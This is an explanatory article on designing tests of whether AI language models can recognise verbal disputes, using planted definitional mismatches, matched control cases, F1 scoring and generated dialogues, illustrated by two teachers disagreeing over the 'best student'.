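# Testing AI models on disputes built around a known difference in word meaning

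## What a verbal dispute is and why researchers construct them

A verbal dispute is an apparent disagreement about the world that arises wholly because the parties differ over what some word means. A substantive dispute is a disagreement that remains when the parties use their words in the same way. The two can look identical, because in both one person asserts a sentence and another denies it. Philosophers have long looked for ways to tell them apart. More recently, researchers who study AI language models have taken up the related question of whether a model reading a conversation can tell that the people in it mean different things by the same word. They often construct the conversation themselves so that they know in advance which word the speakers understand differently.

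The best-known example comes from a 1907 lecture by the American philosopher William James, *What Pragmatism Means* (Standard Ebooks' edition). James came back from a walk to find his camping party arguing about a squirrel. The squirrel clings to one side of a tree trunk while a man stands on the opposite side. The man moves quickly round the tree, but the squirrel moves just as fast and always keeps the trunk between them. The man clearly goes round the tree, but the party disagreed about whether he also goes round the squirrel. They were evenly split, and each side wanted James to give it a majority.

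James replied that the answer depends on what "going round" means. If it means being north of the squirrel, then east, south, west and north again, the man does go round it. If it means being in front of the squirrel, then on its right, behind it, on its left and in front again, he does not, because the squirrel always keeps its belly turned towards him. The campers agreed about where the man and the squirrel were at every moment. Once each path has its own description, both sides can accept that the man completes the first circuit but not the second, so no disagreement remains. Most of the campers accepted this, but one or two called it a "shuffling evasion" and insisted that they meant plain English "round".

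*Verbal disputes*, a University of Hong Kong tutorial, gives a simpler example. One teacher says Cindy is the best student in the class because she has the highest average grade. Another says Betty is the best because she has more A grades. The teachers can agree on what grades each student received.

### The narrow and the broad definition

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, gives two ways to make the idea of a verbal dispute precise. The narrow one uses propositions, where a proposition is what a sentence claims about the world. A dispute over a sentence S is narrowly verbal when S expresses one proposition, p, for the first party and a different one, q, for the second; the first party asserts p, the second denies q, and both accept that p is true and q is false. In the squirrel case, p would be the claim about compass positions and q the claim about front, sides and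 back.

Chalmers thinks this leaves out too much. Suppose Sue says something false that she believes is true. Ann says Sue did not lie. Bob says she did, because he mistakenly thinks "lie" covers any false statement, an idea he would drop after a little thought. Arguably Ann and Bob use the word for the same concept. If so, they disagree about a single proposition, and Ann is right. Yet they agree on what Sue said, what she believed and how much blame she deserves, so their quarrel is as pointless as the one over the squirrel. Something similar can happen when speakers defer to their community on what a word means and one of them is mistaken about the community's meaning.

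Chalmers proposes a broad definition: a dispute over S is verbal when the parties disagree about the meaning of some term in S, and the dispute arises wholly in virtue of that disagreement. If a quarrel about a word made two people enemies who then contradicted each other about everything else, their later disputes would not count as verbal. A rough check is to ask whether the parties would agree on the sentence if they agreed on the word. In his slides, *Verbal Disputes and Philosophical Progress*, Chalmers notes that people who agree on what "planet" means will agree on whether Pluto is one, while people who agree on what "killed" means may still disagree on whether Oswald killed Kennedy. He offers the check as a heuristic with known exceptions. Using it also requires distinguishing what a word means from which things it applies to, since two people who disagree about whether O.J. Simpson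 is a murderer will draw up different lists of murderers but may agree on what murder is.

The broad definition is more practical for building a test, because a designer can give two characters different beliefs about a word without first settling which proposition each character expresses. Philosophers of language disagree on that question.

Many disputes are partly verbal, arising from both a difference in word meaning and a real disagreement. If the two teachers also disagreed about whether Cindy's average is the highest, separating the two senses of "best" would leave that disagreement unresolved. A model's answer would be wrong if it treated their dispute as only about the word or only about the grades.

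People can also appear to agree while meaning different things, which Chalmers calls verbal agreement. *Illusion of Alignment* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives a workplace example. A technical lead tells an engineer to learn Torch before debugging some code, and the engineer agrees. The lead is referring to an old codebase written for Lua-Torch, but the engineer studies PyTorch, its modern relative. A dispute at least shows an onlooker that something is wrong, whereas this transcript contains no objection or hesitation to prompt a second look.

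Whether a dispute is verbal or substantive depends on who the parties are and what else they agree on, not just on the sentence they dispute. Chalmers points out that "the man goes around the squirrel" can also be the subject of a substantive dispute, for instance if everyone agrees that the man went around some animal but they disagree about whether it was a squirrel or a mouse. The same is true of disputes about free will. Compatibilists say that free will is compatible with determinism, the thesis that earlier events and the laws of nature fix everything that happens, and incompatibilists deny it. Chalmers suggests barring the phrase "free will" and seeing what the two sides can still disagree about. He thinks P.F. Strawson and Galen Strawson might still disagree about moral responsibility, while J.J.C. Smart and Derk Pereboom might agree on how much moral responsibility determinism allows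 and differ only over whether "free will" requires more than that.

A test item therefore has to specify what each party believes, both about the word and about everything else that bears on the sentence, rather than just present a sentence labeled "verbal".

### Why designers plant the mismatch

Philosophical disputes are plentiful but hard to use as test items, because philosophers disagree about which ones are verbal. Chalmers observes that "almost every philosophical dispute has been diagnosed as verbal at some point", and his slides list debates in which somebody has alleged a verbal element, including free will (Hume), the existence of objects (Hirsch), consciousness (Block) and justification (Alston). These diagnoses are themselves positions in the debates. If a designer labels the free will dispute "verbal" and marks a model wrong for calling it substantive, the item measures only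 whether the model shares the designer's philosophy. Even James's campers did not all accept his diagnosis, although their dispute was about as clear as such cases get.

One way round this is to ask experts for judgements that are less contentious than a verdict on the whole dispute. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, assume that nobody has realistic access to the true answers on questions such as free will or the right theory of ethics. They therefore collected short texts that argue for a position, paired them with critiques, and had people with expertise rate 951 critiques on points such as how central the attacked claim is to the position and how far the attack succeeds. A model scores well when its ratings resemble the human ones. Philosophers could rate diagnoses of verbal disputes in the same way, but the score would then measure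 agreement with the raters. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that their own ratings are still somewhat subjective, and Cooper alone supplied 946 of the 1,458.

Using a model to do the labelling makes the difficulty worse. Allen and Groth (2025), in *A Benchmark for the Detection of Metalinguistic Disagreements*, wanted to know how often a language model that rejects an entry in a database of facts is objecting to the wording. They had nine models check 250 entries from Wikidata against passages from Wikipedia. A language model acting as a judge then read each model's stated reasons and decided whether they showed a disagreement about meaning. It labelled between 4.0% and 26.4% of the entries as such disagreements, depending on the model being judged. In one case, a model rejected the claim that chocolate is "made from" sugar, on the grounds that sugar is an addition and not a primary ingredient.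 The model may have taken "made from" in a narrow sense, or it may have got a fact about chocolate wrong and produced a reason afterwards, and the exchange does not show which. Allen and Groth acknowledge that no human had validated the judge's labels and that some of the labelled disagreements may be ordinary errors. They propose a benchmark with human annotation to address this.

Planting a mismatch avoids the problem because the designer sets the answer before the conversation begins. To turn the two teachers into a test item, a designer could give each one a private brief, a set of instructions that the other teacher and the tested model never see. One brief defines the best student by average grade and the other by number of A grades, but both contain the same grade book. Whatever the teachers then say, the designer knows that they disagree because they define "best student" differently,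 and knows both definitions. The designer can also use these materials to make comparison cases. The dispute becomes substantive if the teachers share a definition but have conflicting grade books, and partly verbal if both the definitions and the grade books differ.

Liu and colleagues give a similar reason for planting hidden disagreements before they generate the dialogue, which is that nobody can recover the full set from a natural transcript. The label is still accurate only if the dialogue keeps to the design. If one teacher improvises and questions a grade, a dispute the designer labelled verbal becomes only partly verbal.

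### What the tests ask of a model

Because the designer knows each case in detail, a test can ask for more than a yes or no and measure three abilities separately. A model can flag a mismatch by noticing that the parties are using a word differently. It can locate the mismatch by naming the divergent term, the word or phrase to which they attach different meanings. It can also fix the mismatch by proposing a repair that works. In the teachers' case, a model that did all three would point out that they do not disagree about any grade, name "best student" as the divergent term, and suggest that they talk about the highest average and the most A grades instead.

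Success at one of these does not guarantee success at the others. In *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, Wu and Xiao (2026) found that when a prompt gave a familiar word a new meaning, GPT-6-astra followed that meaning on 99.8% of 1,244 items. In a separate set of questions that withheld the definitions, the model answered wrongly on 36.5% of the questions about common words with a special local meaning, against 4.2% for words in their usual sense. Those questions involve one reader and one document, not a dispute, so they do not measure flagging directly. They do suggest that a model's skill with stated definitions is a poor guide to whether it will detect a difference in meaning that nobody has pointed out.

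Fixing a verbal dispute has its own difficulties. *Alignment Games* (Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer, 2026), which presents a framework for repairing misunderstandings between people and AI systems, discusses a request to make a poster "visually appealing for a five-year-old". The person wants bold shapes and little text, but the system produces bright colours and cartoons. If the person replies that the result is too childish, the system may tone down the colours and leave all the text in place, which responds to the complaint without addressing the difference in meaning behind it. Even an accurate repair may not settle the disagreement. If the school has one prize for the best student, the teachers can separate their two senses and still have to choose between them, and that choice depends on what the prize is for.

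Designers have two main ways of producing the mismatch. In scripted dialogues with rival definitions, the parties share the facts and differ over a word, as in the teachers' briefs. In tasks with mismatched knowledge, the parties get different information, which leads to the misunderstanding. The classic example is the MapTask, a collection of recorded conversations in which one person guides another along a route, using maps that differ in ways neither can see. *Grounded Misunderstandings in Asymmetric Dialogue* (Li, Gatt and Poesio, 2025) describes a case in which the guide's map shows two parked vans and the follower's map only one. The guide says to go to the parked van, the follower agrees, and they have different vans in mind. Both know what "parked van" means, so they misunderstand only which van the phrase refers to, and this is not a verbal dispute in Chalmers's sense. As in a verbal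 dispute, though, two people take the same words differently while each assumes the other understands.

Linguists describe that assumption with the term common ground, which means what the parties to a conversation share and take each other to share. An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) shows why the parties must also take each other to share it. Betty emails Fred that she will be in town tomorrow, and separately emails Barney the same news. Both men know it, but neither knows that the other does. If she had emailed them together, the news would have been common ground between them. A planted mismatch is the reverse of the separate emails, because each teacher treats a definition as common ground when the other does not hold it.

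### Precision, recall and F1

Simple accuracy can be a misleading score for such tests. In *Seeing Is Not Sharing* (Li, Gatt and Poesio, 2026), the task is to judge whether the two speakers in a MapTask conversation have the same thing in mind for each of 13,077 expressions. They do in 72.1% of cases, so a model that always answered yes would be right that often without ever finding a misunderstanding.

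Researchers therefore report two other numbers. Precision is the share of the mismatches a model reports that are right. Recall is the share of the planted mismatches that it finds. Suppose a test has 100 dialogues with a planted mismatch and 100 control cases, matched dialogues without one. A model reports a mismatch in 120 dialogues, and 80 of those reports are correct. Its precision is 80/120, or about 67%, and its recall is 80/100, or 80%. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

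F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here that comes to about 73%. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a model cannot make up for very poor precision with perfect recall. But F1 also depends on the mix of cases. A model that reports a mismatch in every dialogue in this test has a recall of 100% and a precision of 50%, and still gets an F1 of 67%. With 900 control cases instead of 100, the same behaviour gives an F1 of about 18%. An F1 score therefore means little without the number of control cases. Allen and Groth ask for control cases in their proposed benchmark to catch false positives.

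As of December 2026, no published benchmark appears to plant rival definitions in a philosophical dispute. The closest is IoA-Suite, by Liu and colleagues, which plants differences beneath apparent agreement in working conversations. The dataset from Cooper and colleagues uses philosophical arguments, but it measures how good a critique is, not whether two parties are talking past each other. Existing methods would be enough to build a test in which two characters have different definitions of "free will" and a model has to sort out their dispute, but such a test is only a proposal for now.

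## Choosing the two meanings and the comparison cases

To plant a mismatch, a designer first chooses a word or phrase and two meanings for it. The running example is the dialogue in the Hong Kong tutorial between two teachers who disagree about the best student in the class, with invented marks added. Each student has taken five papers, and a mark of 90 or above is an A.

| Student | Marks | Average | As |
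|---|---|---|---|
| Betty | 95, 92, 91, 40, 38 | 71.2 | 3 |
| Cindy | 85, 84, 88, 86, 82 | 85 | 0 |

Both teachers see the same marks. The first goes by the highest average and names Cindy, while the second goes by the most As and names Betty.

These two meanings suit a test because each is precise enough to give a definite answer and is something a teacher might actually mean. Liu and colleagues set similar requirements for the differences they plant in IoA-Suite. A judge model checks that the two readings are concrete and distinct, that each is natural for the person who holds it, and that even a careful participant would not think to ask about the difference. Their instructions also discourage differences in priority alone, where one person just cares more about something than the other. If the first teacher only "valued consistency more", the designer could not work out which student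 she would name. The requirement that nobody would think to ask makes sense for differences hidden by apparent agreement, but a designer can relax it for a dispute, where the parties already know something is wrong.

### Invented, ordinary and technical words

The designer could replace "best student" with a made-up word and have the teachers argue about who is the "zelk" of the class. An invented word has no usual meaning to interfere with the one in the brief. Without the definitions, GPT-6-astra wrongly answered 36.5% of Wu and Xiao's questions about redefined common words but only 12.7% of those about invented words. DeepSeek V4 Flash got 44.2% and 25.3% wrong. Models probably fall back on a familiar word's usual meaning.

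Some invented words already have associations that can affect a model's answer. *Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning* (2025) used "wug" as a stand-in for a real word and asked models to define it from one sentence. One model answered "a type of bird", probably because "wug" is the name of a birdlike creature in a famous test of children's grammar. Models may also be less likely to use a new name for something that already has one. *Would you still call this Dax?* (2026) tested models that process images and found that they used an invented name least often for familiar objects.

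The larger problem is that an odd word stands out. A model asked to name the term the two sides use differently would pick "zelk" whether or not it had followed the argument, so a good score on that task would be weak evidence of understanding.

People differ over the meaning of ordinary words without realising it. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (2023), Marti, Wu and colleagues asked 1,799 people questions such as whether a penguin or a whale is more similar to a finch, and asked each question twice. People gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases, but two people picked at random agreed only about half the time. From the answers, the researchers estimated that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty variants of meaning. Participants also overestimated how many people shared their answers. These results make it plausible that two teachers could use "best student" differently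 for years without noticing. They do not show that people would argue about which birds are finches, because judging similarity is different from applying a definition.

If the test gives an ordinary word a new meaning, the designer has to make sure that models do not fall back on the usual one. This used to be a serious obstacle. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) included a task that redefines a familiar symbol or word, for instance by setting π to 462 and asking for its first digit. Every model family scored above chance at its smallest size, but more than half scored at or below chance at their largest. On items from the same task, Wu and Xiao found that GPT-5.6-terra followed the new meaning 95.0% of the time, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so only 63.0% of the time. A designer who uses a language model to play the teachers should therefore check that it can keep to a definition.

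The risk is smaller when both meanings are already in use, as with "best student", which neither teacher is misusing. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026), stating in the prompt that "letter" means mouse raised the probability that a model would complete "The cat chased the tiny gray" with "letter" from 0% to 59%. But a character who called a mouse a letter would sound confused, and a tested model could fairly reply that he was misusing the word.

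Technical words have written definitions and give the characters a believable reason to differ. *Avoiding Conflict*, a paper on how speakers coordinate without sharing concepts, notes that differences in expertise can become differences in what people know about words. For example, one of Wu and Xiao's contracts restricts "Trademarks" to the names in an exhibit. A distributor who must report misuse of the Trademarks need not report misuse of a similar, unlisted name, but someone who knew only the everyday meaning would think the distributor had to.

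The drawback of a technical definition is that it usually carries some authority. If the school handbook defined "best student" by average, the second teacher would be wrong about the school's meaning. The dispute could still be verbal on Chalmers's broad definition, but "she should read the handbook" would also be a reasonable answer, so the designer would have to decide whether to accept it.

Definitions from real documents also make it harder to be sure the answer key is correct. Wu and Xiao had two models check 20 questions from each of their four sources. Both models supported the stored answer on 18 questions about a vocabulary the researchers had designed, 13 about contracts, 5 about a cryptocurrency exchange's documentation and 3 about Reddit slang. One contract question depended on a redacted exhibit. The difference between the designed vocabulary and the other sources is large,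 though the samples are small and models did the checking.

For most purposes, an ordinary phrase with two familiar meanings, such as "best student", seems like the right choice. The designer could then run the same items with the made-up word "zelk" in its place to see how much of a model's difficulty comes from the phrase being familiar.

### How far the two meanings overlap

In many classes, the student with the highest average also has the most As. Both teachers would then name the same student, and nobody listening would learn that they mean different things. The mismatch is therefore harder to find when the two definitions rarely give different answers.

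Suppose there are 20 classes and the definitions pick different students in 3 of them. The teachers discuss 5 classes chosen at random. The probability that they discuss none of the 3 contested classes is

(17/20) × (16/19) × (15/18) × (14/17) × (13/16) ≈ 0.40

so the dialogue exposes a conflict about 60% of the time. In general, if the definitions part on d of N items and the dialogue covers k of them, the probability of at least one conflict is

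1 − C(N − d, k) / C(N, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If the definitions parted on only 1 of the 20 classes, the figure would be 25%. If they parted on 10, it would be 98%. A longer conversation also helps: with 3 contested classes, teachers who discussed 10 classes instead of 5 would expose a conflict 89% of the time.

In the original case, about two dialogues in five contain a planted mismatch that never produces a conflicting verdict. If the teachers give only their verdicts, without reasons, a reader who raises no false alarms can reach a recall of at most about 60%. About three-quarters of the dialogues with a conflict have one over only a single class, which a reader could easily mistake for a misread mark. Choosing the classes by hand would guarantee a conflict, but would also make conflicts more common than in an ordinary staff room. A designer can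 instead sample classes at random and report results separately for dialogues with no conflict, one conflict and several conflicts.

One meaning can also fall entirely inside the other. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) describes one AI agent telling another to flag "high-risk" cases. The first agent means any case that raises a concern, while the second means only severe ones. They disagree only about cases that the first calls high-risk and the second does not, so an observer might conclude that one agent is just more cautious. The same would happen if the teachers were arguing over who is a "strong student" and one required an average of 70 while the other required 80. Betty, with 71.2, would be strong only by the first teacher's standard, and no student could be strong only by the second's.

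Designers who cannot list every possible case have to estimate the overlap from a sample. Schoenegger and colleagues ask two agents whether a term applies to each of a series of shared cases. They count contradictions, where one agent says yes and the other says no, and leave out cases where either is neutral. Because a small sample can understate the true rate of contradiction, they then calculate an upper limit on it. By their formula, 3 contradictions in 20 cases (15%) give an upper limit of about 32% at 95% confidence. Even with no contradictions in 20 cases, the limit is 12%. Getting it below 5%, the threshold in their simulations, would take 52 cases with no contradictions. A low limit matters most for control cases, where the designer wants to say that the parties mean the same thing.

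### Definitions or examples

The simplest way to give a teacher a meaning is to write the definition in her private brief. The designer can then work out which student she should name in any class. The brief should say what the word "means", not what it "may mean". In the translation experiments of *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* (2026), models used a supplied meaning 75% of the time when the prompt used "means", but only 57% of the time when it used "may mean". The designer should also write the definition rather than leave it to the model. Wu and Xiao found that the source's definition raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's accuracy on their designed vocabulary from 70% to 97%, while an explanation the model wrote from its own knowledge raised it only to 71%.

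The alternative is to show each teacher past winners and let her infer the meaning. People learn many words this way, and a teacher who had never seen a definition could not reveal the mismatch by reciting one. Examples also help models with unfamiliar words. In *KoNeoBench* (2026), a test of new Korean words, most models wrote better definitions when they also saw the word in use, and the definitions improved most in getting the meaning right.

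But a few examples usually fit more than one meaning. In *Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning*, a model that saw one sentence containing a stand-in for "jerky" defined it as a sudden, high-pitched sound. The teachers would face the same difficulty. If a teacher sees the winners of 5 random classes out of 20, the arithmetic from the last section gives a 40% chance that those winners fit both definitions, and then nobody can tell which one she has learned. The examples need to include contested classes, and the designer should test each teacher on further contested classes before the conversation starts.

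Schoenegger and colleagues used labelled examples to create different meanings. They trained two copies of a small model on 150 examples each, covering six content-moderation terms such as "harmful" and "spam", with a different mix of labels for each copy. The copies then contradicted each other in 5.3% of their verdicts on new material. The researchers had to measure the size of the difference after training. With written definitions, a designer can set it in advance, which is a good reason to start with definitions and keep examples for a later, more lifelike version.

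### The comparison cases

The designer also needs cases that look like the verbal dispute but have a different diagnosis. The designer can make most of them by combining each choice of definitions with each choice of facts.

On a second mark sheet, Betty's last two marks are 90 and 88 instead of 40 and 38, which raises her average to 91.2 and gives her four As. Cindy's marks stay the same. A third sheet has the original marks with the two students' names swapped by mistake.

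| Case | First teacher | Second teacher | They name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal dispute | Average, original sheet | Most As, original sheet | Cindy; Betty |
| Substantive dispute | Average, original sheet | Average, altered sheet | Cindy; Betty |
| Partly verbal dispute | Average, original sheet | Most As, altered sheet | Cindy; Betty |
| No dispute | Average, original sheet | Average, original sheet | Cindy; Cindy |
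| Verbal agreement | Average, swapped names | Most As, original sheet | Betty; Betty |

In all three disputes the first teacher names Cindy and the second names Betty, so a model cannot use the verdicts to distinguish the disputes. It has to use what the teachers say about their reasons and the marks. The substantive dispute is the most useful control. If the only controls were conversations without a dispute, a model could get a perfect score by noticing that people were arguing. Those conversations are still worth including because they catch a model that reports mismatches in meaning between people who understand each other.

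For the partly verbal dispute, the answer key should record what would happen if the teachers settled on each definition or each set of marks, not just "partly verbal". If they agree to go by the average, the dispute continues, because the second teacher's sheet gives Betty 91.2. If they agree to go by the number of As, both name Betty, although they still disagree about two of her marks. Establishing that Betty got 40 and 38 would leave them disagreeing about the word, but if she got 90 and 88, she comes first on either definition.

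In the verbal agreement, both teachers name Betty, but only because their differences cancel out. The first teacher goes by the average, and that teacher's sheet gives Betty Cindy's average of 85. The second goes by the number of As and has a sheet showing Betty's three As. If both went by the average, the first would name Betty and the second Cindy. If both went by As, the first would name Cindy and the second Betty. As in the partly verbal dispute, the teachers have different definitions and different facts, so a designer cannot label the case from the briefs without working out what each teacher would say.

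A mismatch in meaning can also make no difference. If both teachers have the altered sheet, Betty wins on either definition, so they will agree on her even if they mean different things by "best student". Whether a model should get credit for pointing out the mismatch depends on what the test is for. Liu and colleagues count a hidden disagreement only where two people would commit to different things on an issue at stake in the conversation. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (Abbaschian, 2026) similarly requires a misunderstanding to be large enough to affect what people do. On either view, the teachers' mismatch is harmless until they discuss a class where the two definitions pick different students.

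*When Do Misunderstandings Matter?* reports on 131 interviews about tobacco use, in which people varied surprisingly in what they took phrases such as "smoking" and "every day" to mean. The researchers then asked the questions again with standard definitions. A designer can run the same check on the teachers by giving both the same definition and seeing whether either changes her answer.

Survey research also has a precedent for matching the cases closely. In *Misunderstanding Standardized Language in Research Interviews*, Schober, Conrad and Fricker (2004) took questions with official definitions from US government surveys and had people answer them about fictional characters. In one scenario, Pat babysits for different families on different days, which counts as one job under the official definition, though many people might say several. In the matched scenario, she babysits for one family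 all week. The two scenarios differ only in the detail that makes the definition matter. Each person received six complicated scenarios and six straightforward ones, and the researchers varied which questions came in which form. The teachers' cases need similar balancing. If the teacher who goes by the average always spoke first, or Betty always had the most As, a model could learn to use that pattern instead of the conversation.

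This set of cases is a proposal. Published tests contain parts of it, but nobody appears to have run the whole set on a language model.

### Six kinds of hidden difference

People can misunderstand each other even when they mean the same thing by a word, so a designer also has to decide which differences to include in the test. Liu and colleagues sort hidden differences into six kinds. The examples in this table apply them to the teachers.

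| Kind | What differs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | The meaning of a shared term | "Best student" is the highest average or the most As |
| Referential | The particular thing each has in mind | There were two tests last week, and each teacher is thinking of a different one |
| Criterial | The standard for judging that they have met an agreed goal | Both want the marks checked; one would re-add the totals, the other would re-mark the papers |
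| Scopal | The boundaries of a task | One includes coursework when going through the term's marks, the other only exams |
| Presuppositional | Something one takes for granted and the other does not | One believes the head has excluded anyone who failed a paper |
| Procedural | The method for doing what they agreed | Both will tell the parents, one by phone and the other by letter |

Each dialogue in IoA-Suite contains at least one definitional difference, though these make up only about a quarter of all the differences. Only definitional differences are always terminological, meaning that they concern what a word or phrase means. Referential, presuppositional and procedural differences normally are not. For example, the teachers who are thinking of different tests have a referential difference, as does the MapTask pair with their two parked vans.

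A criterial or scopal difference may or may not be a difference in what the phrase means. One way to tell is to ask whether each person would accept the other's version as a correct use of the phrase. The teacher who plans to phone would agree that a letter also tells the parents, so the two teachers differ only about method. But if the teacher who wants to re-mark the papers would deny that re-adding the totals counts as "checking the marks", the two differ over the meaning of the phrase as well. Teachers also differ over the meaning of "the term's marks" if one would reject a list without coursework as incomplete.

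The best-student dispute could change category in this way. Both teachers could take "best student" to mean the most able student, and disagree about whether averages or As are better evidence of ability. They could then say exactly the same things about Betty and Cindy, but their dispute would be a substantive one about how to measure ability. The brief therefore has to state whether the teacher uses "best student" to mean the student with the highest average, or only uses the average to judge who deserves that description.

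Some of the planted differences in IoA-Suite are just as hard to classify as differences in meaning. In one dialogue, two colleagues at an investment firm agree that a forecasting model has brought "clear economic gains". One has in mind profits in a simulation before trading costs, and the other has in mind profits that would remain after those costs at the scale of a large institution. They might mean different things by "economic gains", or they might mean the same thing and demand different evidence for it. If a benchmark scores models on naming the divergent term, its designers need to settle such cases before marking an answer wrong.

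## Writing the dialogues and checking that the mismatch survives

Once the designer has fixed the two definitions and the facts, the next step is to write a conversation that is consistent with them. Nobody appears to have done this for a planted verbal dispute, but Liu and colleagues did it for hidden disagreements when they built IoA-Suite, and much of their procedure applies here.

### How IoA-Suite came together

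Each dialogue starts from a seed made up of a professional domain, a type of task, and the title and abstract of a real publication. The six domains include medicine and law, and the five types of task include planning and troubleshooting. The publication gives the characters something specific to talk about. Liu and colleagues spread the seeds evenly over the 30 combinations of domain and task, and used different publications for training and testing.

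GPT-5.4 then invents two participants. Each has a public profile (role, expertise and background) that the other can see, a private agenda of goals they pursue without mentioning, and a few tacit assumptions they consider too obvious to state. In the same step, the model creates two to four differences between them, at least one of them definitional. For each difference, it records the phrase both people will use, what each means by it, and why neither will notice. In the Torch example, the phrase would be "learn Torch", and neither person would notice because each thinks only one version could be relevant. The model also outlines a conversation that uses every phrase.

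In the second stage, GPT-5.4 writes the whole conversation. Liu and colleagues tell it to be an "omniscient author" who knows what both characters mean but writes each as unaware of the other's private thoughts. Every turn has an inner thought and a spoken line. The thoughts can state what the speaker means, but the spoken lines must never explain or debate a planted difference in meaning.

GPT-5.4 also judges each item after every stage, and accepts it only if it gets full marks on every criterion in the table below. If an item falls short, the model gets one more attempt with the judge's feedback. If it fails again, the item is discarded. The finished dataset has 1,200 dialogues for training, 120 for validation during development and 300 for testing.

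The same model wrote and scored the dialogues, so Liu and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro, a model from another company, score the test set again. Two PhD students also scored 60 of the test dialogues independently, after practising together on five others. The table gives the average scores.

| Criterion | Maximum | Gemini, 300 dialogues | Gemini, 60 dialogues | People, same 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
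| Subtlety: a careful participant would not think to ask | 3 | 2.65 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| Specificity: the two readings are concrete and distinct | 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.98 |
| Believability: each reading suits the person who holds it | 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Naturalness: it could pass as a real meeting | 3 | 2.63 | 2.60 | 2.39 |
| Implicitness: the other speaker would assume agreement | 3 | 2.66 | 2.77 | 2.45 |
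| Coverage: every planted phrase comes up | 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Profile consistency: the speakers stay in character | 3 | 2.99 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

The people and Gemini agreed closely about the planted differences but not about the conversations, which the people found less natural and less implicit than Gemini did. A 2 for implicitness means that a careful listener might stop to ask what the speaker meant, and a 1 means that a speaker explains it outright. The human ratings for implicitness averaged 2.45, so more than a quarter of them must have been below 3, although GPT-5.4 had given all of these dialogues full marks. Liu and colleagues point to the known tendency of model judges to overrate text written by models. A designer should therefore not rely on a model alone to find the line that gives a definition away.

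The planted differences seem to be present, since GPT-5.4's F1 rose from 49.5% to 84.4% when it could also read the characters' private material. But Liu and colleagues note that the writing can introduce other disagreements by accident, and they exclude questions that uncover these from the main score. Excluding questions would not work for a verbal dispute, because an accidental disagreement about the facts would make the label wrong.

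### Turning hidden disagreement into an open dispute

The main limit of IoA-Suite for this purpose is that its dialogues end in apparent agreement rather than apparent disagreement. Sensible people in the teachers' position might soon ask each other what they mean by "best", so the designer has to keep them arguing without letting them ask. Three requirements, which are only a proposal, would adapt the procedure to disputes.

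Each teacher's claims about the students must be true under that teacher's own definitions. On the original mark sheet, the first teacher can say that Cindy is the best student and Betty is not, and the second can say the reverse. A short program can check these claims against the marks. The requirement should cover only claims about the students. If the first teacher tells the second that he is wrong, she is mistaken, because what he means is true. The dialogues can still include such remarks, since they are common in verbal disputes.

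Neither teacher may state their definition, but both should give reasons that reflect it, because the verdicts alone do not distinguish the verbal dispute from the substantive one. Each should also accept the other's facts. For example, the first might say that Cindy has never written a bad paper, and the second might agree but reply that she has never written a brilliant one either, while Betty has written three. If the first accepts this and still insists on Cindy, the reader knows that they are not arguing about the marks.

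The teachers could still both mean "most able student" and disagree about what shows ability. The designer can rule this out by adding a line in which both agree that Betty is probably the more gifted of the two. If the first teacher still says that Cindy is the best student, she cannot mean "most able". The designer could also write each item in several versions, from bare verdicts to stated definitions, to find out how much the teachers have to reveal before a model gets the diagnosis right.

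Finally, the quarrel must end when both teachers have the same definition. The designer reruns the conversation from the beginning, once with each definition, and the teachers should agree on a student each time. If they still argue, either the briefs contain another disagreement or the models are arguing because they were instructed to.

This check needs a comparison, because models that argue with each other tend to end up agreeing anyway. Simhi, Nikankin and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Forest for the Trees*, gave two copies of a model opposing views on a choice between two options, such as whether a manager should meet a target at other people's expense. The copies then argued for ten rounds, and disagreement became less common as they went on. Two numbers describe the pattern fairly well: *a*, the chance that a pair in agreement disagrees in the next round, and *b*, the chance that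 a pair in disagreement comes to agree. If every pair starts out disagreeing, the share in agreement after *t* rounds is

b/(a + b) × [1 − (1 − a − b)^t]

On average, this formula's predictions were about 7 percentage points off. With invented values of 0.05 for *a* and 0.10 for *b*, it predicts that 26% of pairs agree after three rounds and 54% after ten. Over half the teachers' quarrels would then end within ten rounds even if their definitions never changed. The designer should therefore run the original briefs equally often and see whether sharing a definition ends more of the quarrels.

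A teacher who gives in also spoils the item. If the first teacher starts agreeing with Betty while still under a brief to go by the average, her new claim is false under her own definition. Short dialogues leave less time for this to happen.

### Leaks and other clues

A designer can have one model write both teachers, as Liu and colleagues did, or have two models play one teacher each. A single model has both definitions, so it can plan the quarrel, but it may write characters who avoid the crucial question unnaturally. With two models, neither has the other's definition. *Echoing* (2025) describes such an environment, in which neither agent can see the other's tools, results or reasoning.

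However, separate models may reveal their briefs. In *SOTOPIA-TOM* (2026), agents hold some facts they can share with everyone, some they can share only in private messages and some they must keep secret. The best model scored 0.62 out of 1 for managing this information. The score covers getting information to the right people as well as keeping secrets, so it does not mean that 38% of secrets leaked. Longer conversations may also give a model more chances to leak information, so *Loose Lips* (2026) compares leaks in dialogues of one and six turns.

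Searching the dialogues for words such as "average" will find only the most obvious leaks. It will miss a teacher who says the best student is the one who comes out on top "when you add it all up", so people should also read the dialogues and mark any sentence that tells them what the speaker means by "best student".

The wording can also give the answer away without revealing a definition. Suppose the teachers say "best student" nine times in each verbal dispute but only three times in each substantive one. A model could then flag the mismatch and name the right term by noticing the repetition. Every dialogue in IoA-Suite contains planted differences, so it has no clean dialogues that would reveal such a pattern. With matched control cases, a designer can train a simple classifier on word counts alone and check which words it relies on. Words used to challenge a mark are fair evidence of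 a substantive dispute, but if the classifier relies on "depends" or on the number of times "best" appears, the designer needs to rewrite the dialogues.

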